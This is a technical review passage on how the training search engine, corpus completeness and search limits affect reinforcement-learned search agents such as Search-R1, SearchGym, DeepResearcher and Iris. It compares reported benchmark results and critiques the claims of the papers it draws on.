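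### How the engine takes part in training

According to *PaperSearchQA* (2026), Search-R1 and R1-Searcher were the first open search agents to learn question answering by reinforcement learning with a reward based only on the final answer. The agent sees no examples of good searches. It makes several independent attempts at each training question, often eight or sixteen. Each attempt consists of reasoning, queries, search results and an answer, which a program compares with the reference answer. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

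In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), attempt i out of G has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is its reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in the two correct attempts, including the queries. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question.

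Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, describe a training goal that amounts to making the average reward as large as possible. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y}P_\theta(y\mid x_i,R)\,r(x_i,y)$$

Here x_i is one of the N training questions, y is a whole attempt, r is its reward, and P_θ is the probability that the agent makes that attempt when it uses the search engine R. The engine's parameters stay fixed, and developers usually exclude the retrieved text from the loss because the agent didn't write it. But the engine's results help determine which attempts earn a reward. With BM25, a query may succeed only if it repeats a rare name exactly, while a dense retriever may find the same page from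 a description. Training can therefore reinforce different queries depending on which engine the agent uses.

### Four sources of search results

The first is a fixed local corpus, such as Search-R1's 2018 Wikipedia, which makes training cheap and repeatable. *Agentic-R* (2026) also trains the retriever on that corpus, alternating between training the agent with a fixed retriever and training the retriever on the agent's attempts. The agent and retriever could become fitted to each other, like the jointly trained readers and retrievers described earlier.

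ZeroSearch, a 2025 method, replaces the search engine used in training with a language model that writes imitation search results. It needs no corpus, but the results can contain only what that model has learned or makes up. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several agents, all built on Qwen2.5-7B. ZeroSearch's agent averaged 39.9 over seven question sets. Two versions of Search-R1 that used different learning algorithms averaged 39.7 and 52.6, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the imitation engine.

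SearchGym is an invented world. A program creates fictional people, places and organisations and the relations between them, and a language model writes a Wikipedia-style page about each entity, for a total of about 3,600 pages. For every relation, the system generates 15 search queries and keeps the relation only if at least five of them find the right page. It then combines the relations it kept into more than 41,000 questions that take up to 12 steps to answer. Every question should therefore be answerable by searching, and the agent can't know the answer in advance because the facts are fictional.

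The fourth source is the live web. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a commercial search service and let it open the pages it found. They argue that people who train on a fixed corpus wrongly assume that it contains all the necessary information.

### When training rewards guesses

The standard local corpus lacks some of the information needed to answer the training questions. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2018 Wikipedia passages with the documents marked as supporting evidence in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of multi-step questions, and found that 295,331 of these documents were missing. Of the 9,000 training questions drawn from these sets, 3,321 had missing evidence.

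Some of these 3,321 questions still affected training, even though their marked evidence was not there to find. A question produces a training signal only when some of its eight attempts are correct and others are wrong. An agent trained with Search-R1's method answered 1,697 of the questions correctly at least once. It answered 831 of those correctly on all eight attempts, so they produced no signal. The other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, had mixed results, and training reinforced the correct attempts. Three other training methods produced between 698 and 890 such cases. Most of these correct answers probably came from the model's parameters, and reinforcing such answers is also how readers trained on poor passages learn to rely on memory. Some may have been legitimate, because another passage can contain the same fact.

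Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and trained Qwen3-8B again with all four methods. Search-R1's method rewards only the final answer, while the other three also assign credit to individual steps. The table shows average exact match over five question sets, always tested on the completed corpus:

| Method | 2018 corpus, all 9,000 questions | Only the 5,679 answerable questions | Completed corpus, all 9,000 questions |
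|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 45.8–46.1 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8–46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 46.8–47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.0–44.9 | 44.6 |

(The middle column gives the scores for agents trained on the two corpora. The paper contains two tables of these results, which disagree about which score belongs to which corpus.)

Training on the incomplete corpus lowered scores by 2 to 6 points. With the unanswerable questions removed, the choice of corpus changed scores by at most about one point, so those questions caused the drop.

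The middle column also shows that the unanswerable questions hurt training. Removing them raised every method's score by 1.4 to 4.2 points, even though the agents then trained on a third fewer questions. Making them answerable instead added another 1.2 to 3.7 points for three methods, presumably because the agents got more useful practice. Each score seems to come from a single training run, so the exact split between the two gains is uncertain.

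The best and worst training methods differ by 4.9 points on the completed corpus, about as much as the corpus changed the scores. Zhao and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that the corpus matters more than the training method. The losses were also concentrated in the three question sets that supplied the training questions. On PopQA, a set of simpler questions about people and things, two methods showed almost no loss, one lost 2.6 points and the fourth gained 2.6.

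Training on a complete corpus was usually better, even for agents that later searched an incomplete one. When Zhao and colleagues tested on the 2018 corpus, three methods scored 0.9 to 4.1 points higher if the agents had trained on the completed corpus instead of the 2018 one, and Tree-GRPO scored about the same. The deployment corpus had a larger effect, with every agent scoring 7 to 10 points lower on the 2018 corpus than on the completed one. Akimoto and colleagues' readers, unlike most of these agents, did best when training matched the test.

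Other developers filter their questions. Zheng and colleagues dropped any question that their starting model could answer without searching in any of ten tries. *Iris* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), a report on two search agents, describes a filter that keeps a generated question only if a reference model fails it without documents and solves it when given the evidence. This removes guessable questions and those with wrong reference answers. Unlike SearchGym's 15 queries, the filter doesn't check whether the search engine can find the evidence.

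### Habits learned from a weak engine

Jin and colleagues trained four agents from the same seven-billion-parameter model, each with a different engine searching the 2018 Wikipedia, and tested each agent with the engine it was trained on. Average exact match over seven question sets was 24.1 with random passages, 35.2 with BM25, 37.9 with E5 and approximate search, and 43.0 with E5 and exact search.

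The training engine also affected how often the agents searched. The agent trained with random passages soon stopped searching, which made sense when the results were useless but would be a bad habit in deployment. With BM25, the agent gradually ran more searches, apparently to make up for poor results. With E5, it settled on a moderate number.

The limit on the number of searches is also part of the environment. Zhao and colleagues used Search-R1's method to train an agent with a limit of eight turns. It scored 44.3 with that limit and 21.0 with a limit of four. It averaged four searches per question, so the lower limit probably ended many attempts before the agent could answer. Agents trained with GiGPO, which searched less, were almost unaffected. Raising the limit did no harm but barely helped, since no agent trained with four turns gained more than 0.3 points from having more. Lowering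 the limit to save money could therefore do more damage than replacing the search engine.

### Does the agent learn a general way of searching?

Several groups argue that an agent learns a search policy that doesn't depend on the engine. The agent has to split a question into parts, notice what is still unknown and decide when it has enough evidence, and these tasks are much the same with any search tool. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches these skills, an agent trained on a cheap engine should work on a better one. But the best wording for a query and the right number of searches depend on the engine, as the BM25 agent's behaviour shows.

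The most direct test is to change the engine under a trained agent. Jin and colleagues did this with three of their agents and four engines, including Google, which none of the agents had used in training. They used 512 questions from three sets: Bamboogle (two-step questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Combining the three sets gives these percentages of correct answers:

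| Trained with | BM25 | E5, approximate | E5, exact | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 44.1 |
| E5, approximate | 27.3 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 48.0 |
| E5, exact | 28.9 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 47.3 |

In the first three columns, the agent trained on the engine used in the test never does best, which suggests that agents did not become fitted to their training engine. The test engine matters far more than the training engine, and every agent improved by at least 15 points when it moved from its training engine to Google.

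The agent trained with BM25 scored three to four points below the others on Google, which may be a lasting effect of its training. The difference is small for a set of 512 questions, where a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The agents may also differ more than their GPQA scores suggest. GPQA questions are multiple-choice with four options, and no agent scored above 33% with any engine, so searching barely helped.

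The three training engines all searched the same encyclopedia. No agent trained with Google, so the test shows that these agents could use a better engine, but not how they would compare with an agent trained on it. BrowseComp-Plus has a fixed collection of web pages, so it could be used to test the same switch between training and deployment engines on much harder questions.

Better query writing may not be the main thing that transfers. Zhao and colleagues took their trained agents' searches on 2,000 new questions and, at each step, had the untrained model write a query from the same search history. They then measured how many of the supporting documents each query found:

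| Training method | Trained agent's queries | Untrained model's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.2% | 41.7% |
| GiGPO | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| IGPO | 43.1% | 43.6% |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8% | 42.6% |

Only GiGPO made the queries clearly better, but Search-R1's agent learned to find new documents instead of repeating earlier results. Its results overlapped with earlier ones by 4.2%, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model. Much of what these agents learned must therefore be about what to look for next, when to stop or how to write the answer.

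A model that plans searches can also transfer between readers. *AI-SearchPlanner* (Mei, Yang and Chen, 2025) trained a small model to plan searches for a fixed reader, Qwen3-32B, then paired it with three other readers without retraining. With DeepSeek-V3, planning raised the average score over seven Wikipedia-based question sets from 53.5, for a single search without planning, to 61.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 45.7 to 55.4. The gain was smallest with the strongest reader, DeepSeek-R1, whose score rose from 62.0 to 64.8.

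### From Wikipedia to the live web

#### A direct comparison

In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison of local and live training. Their agent answers questions about images using image search and text search. They trained two versions, each for one pass over 6,549 questions. One sent its text searches to a local copy of Wikipedia from 2025, with E5 as the retriever, and the other sent them to Google. On five test sets, the local version averaged 48.83% and the live version scored 1.88 points higher. Tool calls took 457 seconds in local training and about 13 times as long, 6,018 seconds, in live training. Total training time grew by a smaller factor because it also includes the model's own computation.

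The small gap is good evidence for local training, but the local agent did learn from some live-web material, because both versions used the same image-search results, saved from Google in advance. Yan and colleagues also stopped the comparison after one training pass, while their full agent trained for two, so the gap could grow or shrink with more training.

The paper attributes much of the transfer to a special reward. Before training, the model tried each question eight times without tools, and questions it failed every time were marked as needing a search. During training, the agent earned extra reward for searching on those questions, even if the search found nothing, and for answering the rest directly. This is meant to keep an incomplete corpus from discouraging useful searches. But an agent trained without this reward averaged 52.6% on the five sets, nearly the same as the full agent's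 52.8%. The agent without the reward searched on almost every question, so the reward mainly prevented unnecessary searches.

In another test, Yan and colleagues sent the same agent-written queries for 246 questions to both engines. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with the local ones. This shows that Google returned more useful results for these queries. They call it proof that the agent's search logic is independent of the engine, but Google could have returned more useful results even if the queries were poorly suited to it. Testing their claim would require comparing these queries with ones from an agent trained on Google.

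#### Comparisons that leave more open

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used a language model to write difficult questions from Wikipedia and a search agent to check how many searches each one needed. They trained agents on the 2018 Wikipedia and tested them with Google, without further training. On GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, their seven-billion-parameter agent scored 24.0%, compared with 15.6% and 14.6% for agents trained on older question sets. These percentages match 23, 15 and 14 correct answers out of 96, but the paper reports 103 questions. On BrowseComp, a much harder set of web research questions, their agent scored 2.6% and the better of the other two scored 2.1%, a difference of about one question.

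All of these agents trained on Wikipedia, so SAGE shows that the benefit of better training questions can persist when the search engine changes. It includes no agent trained on Google, so it can't show how much the change lowered performance.

SearchGym's results include a pair of agents that seems to offer this comparison. ASearcher, an agent by Gao and colleagues (2025), exists in a version trained on a local corpus and another trained on the web. Zhang and colleagues tested both on live search and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. Here are their percentages as numbers of questions, taking the second benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, to have 100:

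| Agent | Training environment | GAIA (103 questions) | xbench-DeepSearch (100 questions) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | Local corpus | 27 | 43 | 70 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 40 | 32 | 72 |
| SearchGym | Invented world | 44 | 49 | 93 |

Live training looks much better on GAIA alone (38.83% compared with 26.21%) and much worse on xbench-DeepSearch (32.00% compared with 43.00%). With the two benchmarks combined, the two versions score almost the same. Each gap is only about 1.6 to 2 standard errors, so both could be largely chance. The two versions may also have trained on different questions.

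When Zhang and colleagues tested with the 2018 Wikipedia, the locally trained ASearcher averaged 56.6 over seven question sets and the web-trained version averaged 54.6. This is what one would expect if training on the deployment engine helps a little.

SearchGym's agent did best on live search even though it had trained on only a few thousand fictional pages. Its questions and training schedule differed from ASearcher's, and it had learned to open pages instead of relying on search-result snippets. It opened 0.9 pages per question, while the web-trained ASearcher opened 0.07. When Zhang and colleagues left out the later stage of training, which contained the most complex questions, the GAIA score fell from 42.7% to 28.2%, a larger difference than that between ASearcher's two versions. A version trained without the ability to choose which pages to open scored 35.9%.

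Moving from the web to SearchGym's invented world was harder. There, the seven-billion-parameter ASearcher trained on the web answered 24.5% of the simple questions, while SearchGym's own agent of that size answered 71.6%. The gap isn't only due to the engine, because SearchGym's agent had practised on questions of this kind. But it shows that training on the live web doesn't prepare an agent for every other search system. An operator with a private corpus has more reason to worry about this result than about the move from Wikipedia to Google.

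### What live training adds, and what it costs

An agent searching the live web faces problems that a clean local corpus does not have. Pages may be broken, very long or mostly irrelevant, and some sites block automated visitors or send them unrelated text. Search results also change over time, which can change the agent's answers even if its accuracy stays the same, as can happen when an index grows.

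Training DeepResearcher on live web search took a good deal of engineering. Training could produce about 4,096 search and page requests at once, which Zheng and colleagues spread over 50 servers. Search providers limited the number of requests per second, so the system had to retry failed ones. A separate reading agent went through long pages in segments and passed on only the relevant parts. The system also reused stored results when a query recurred within a set period, such as seven days, and Zheng and colleagues had removed time-sensitive questions from the training data. As a result, even live training left out much of how the web changes over time.

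Zheng and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement for developing robust research capabilities". On Bamboogle, a judge model marked 72.8% of the answers from their agent, DeepResearcher, as correct, compared with 57.6% for a Search-R1 agent using a local corpus. But in Jin and colleagues' test, switching an agent trained on E5 with exact search to Google raised its exact match on Bamboogle from 42.4 to 56.0, without any live training. The two tests score answers differently, but they suggest that most of DeepResearcher's lead could come from being tested with a better search engine.

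R1-Searcher is the fairer comparison because it also used web search in the test. It scored 65.6%, 7.2 points below DeepResearcher. However, R1-Searcher restricted its web searches to Wikipedia and always summarised the first three results, while DeepResearcher could search the whole web and choose which pages to read. The two also trained on different data.

Cost is the main argument for training on a local corpus. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one pass over 30,000 questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 searches and costs more than $500. A company could easily pay for one such run, but careful research needs many. Zhao and colleagues did about 100 training and test runs, and they cite the price of web searches as their reason for using only local corpora.

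### Recent strong agents

*Iris* trains two search agents, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, by alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning. The agents first imitate successful searches by a stronger model, then practise on live search with reinforcement learning. The team adds the agents' best attempts on difficult questions to the next round of imitation. During reinforcement learning, another model on the team's own computers judges the answers and condenses each page into a short summary. The agents therefore adapt to the summariser as well as the search engine, and replacing either would change their environment.

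The larger agent scored 88.6% on BrowseComp and the smaller one 82.2%, compared with 2.6% for SAGE's agent. *Iris* also lists 91.2% for Kimi-K3 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on the live web is only one possible reason for such scores. The software around the Iris agents also deletes the record of a search when it grows too long and starts the question again. Without this step, the two agents scored 72.6% and 64.7%, which is 16 and 17.5 points lower.

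*Iris* doesn't compare its agents with versions trained on a local corpus, so it can't show how much training with live search contributed. The comparisons that change the training engine or corpus all used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models might transfer more easily because they are better at searching before training starts. But they also attempt much longer searches, in which broken pages and misleading results have more chances to affect the answer.
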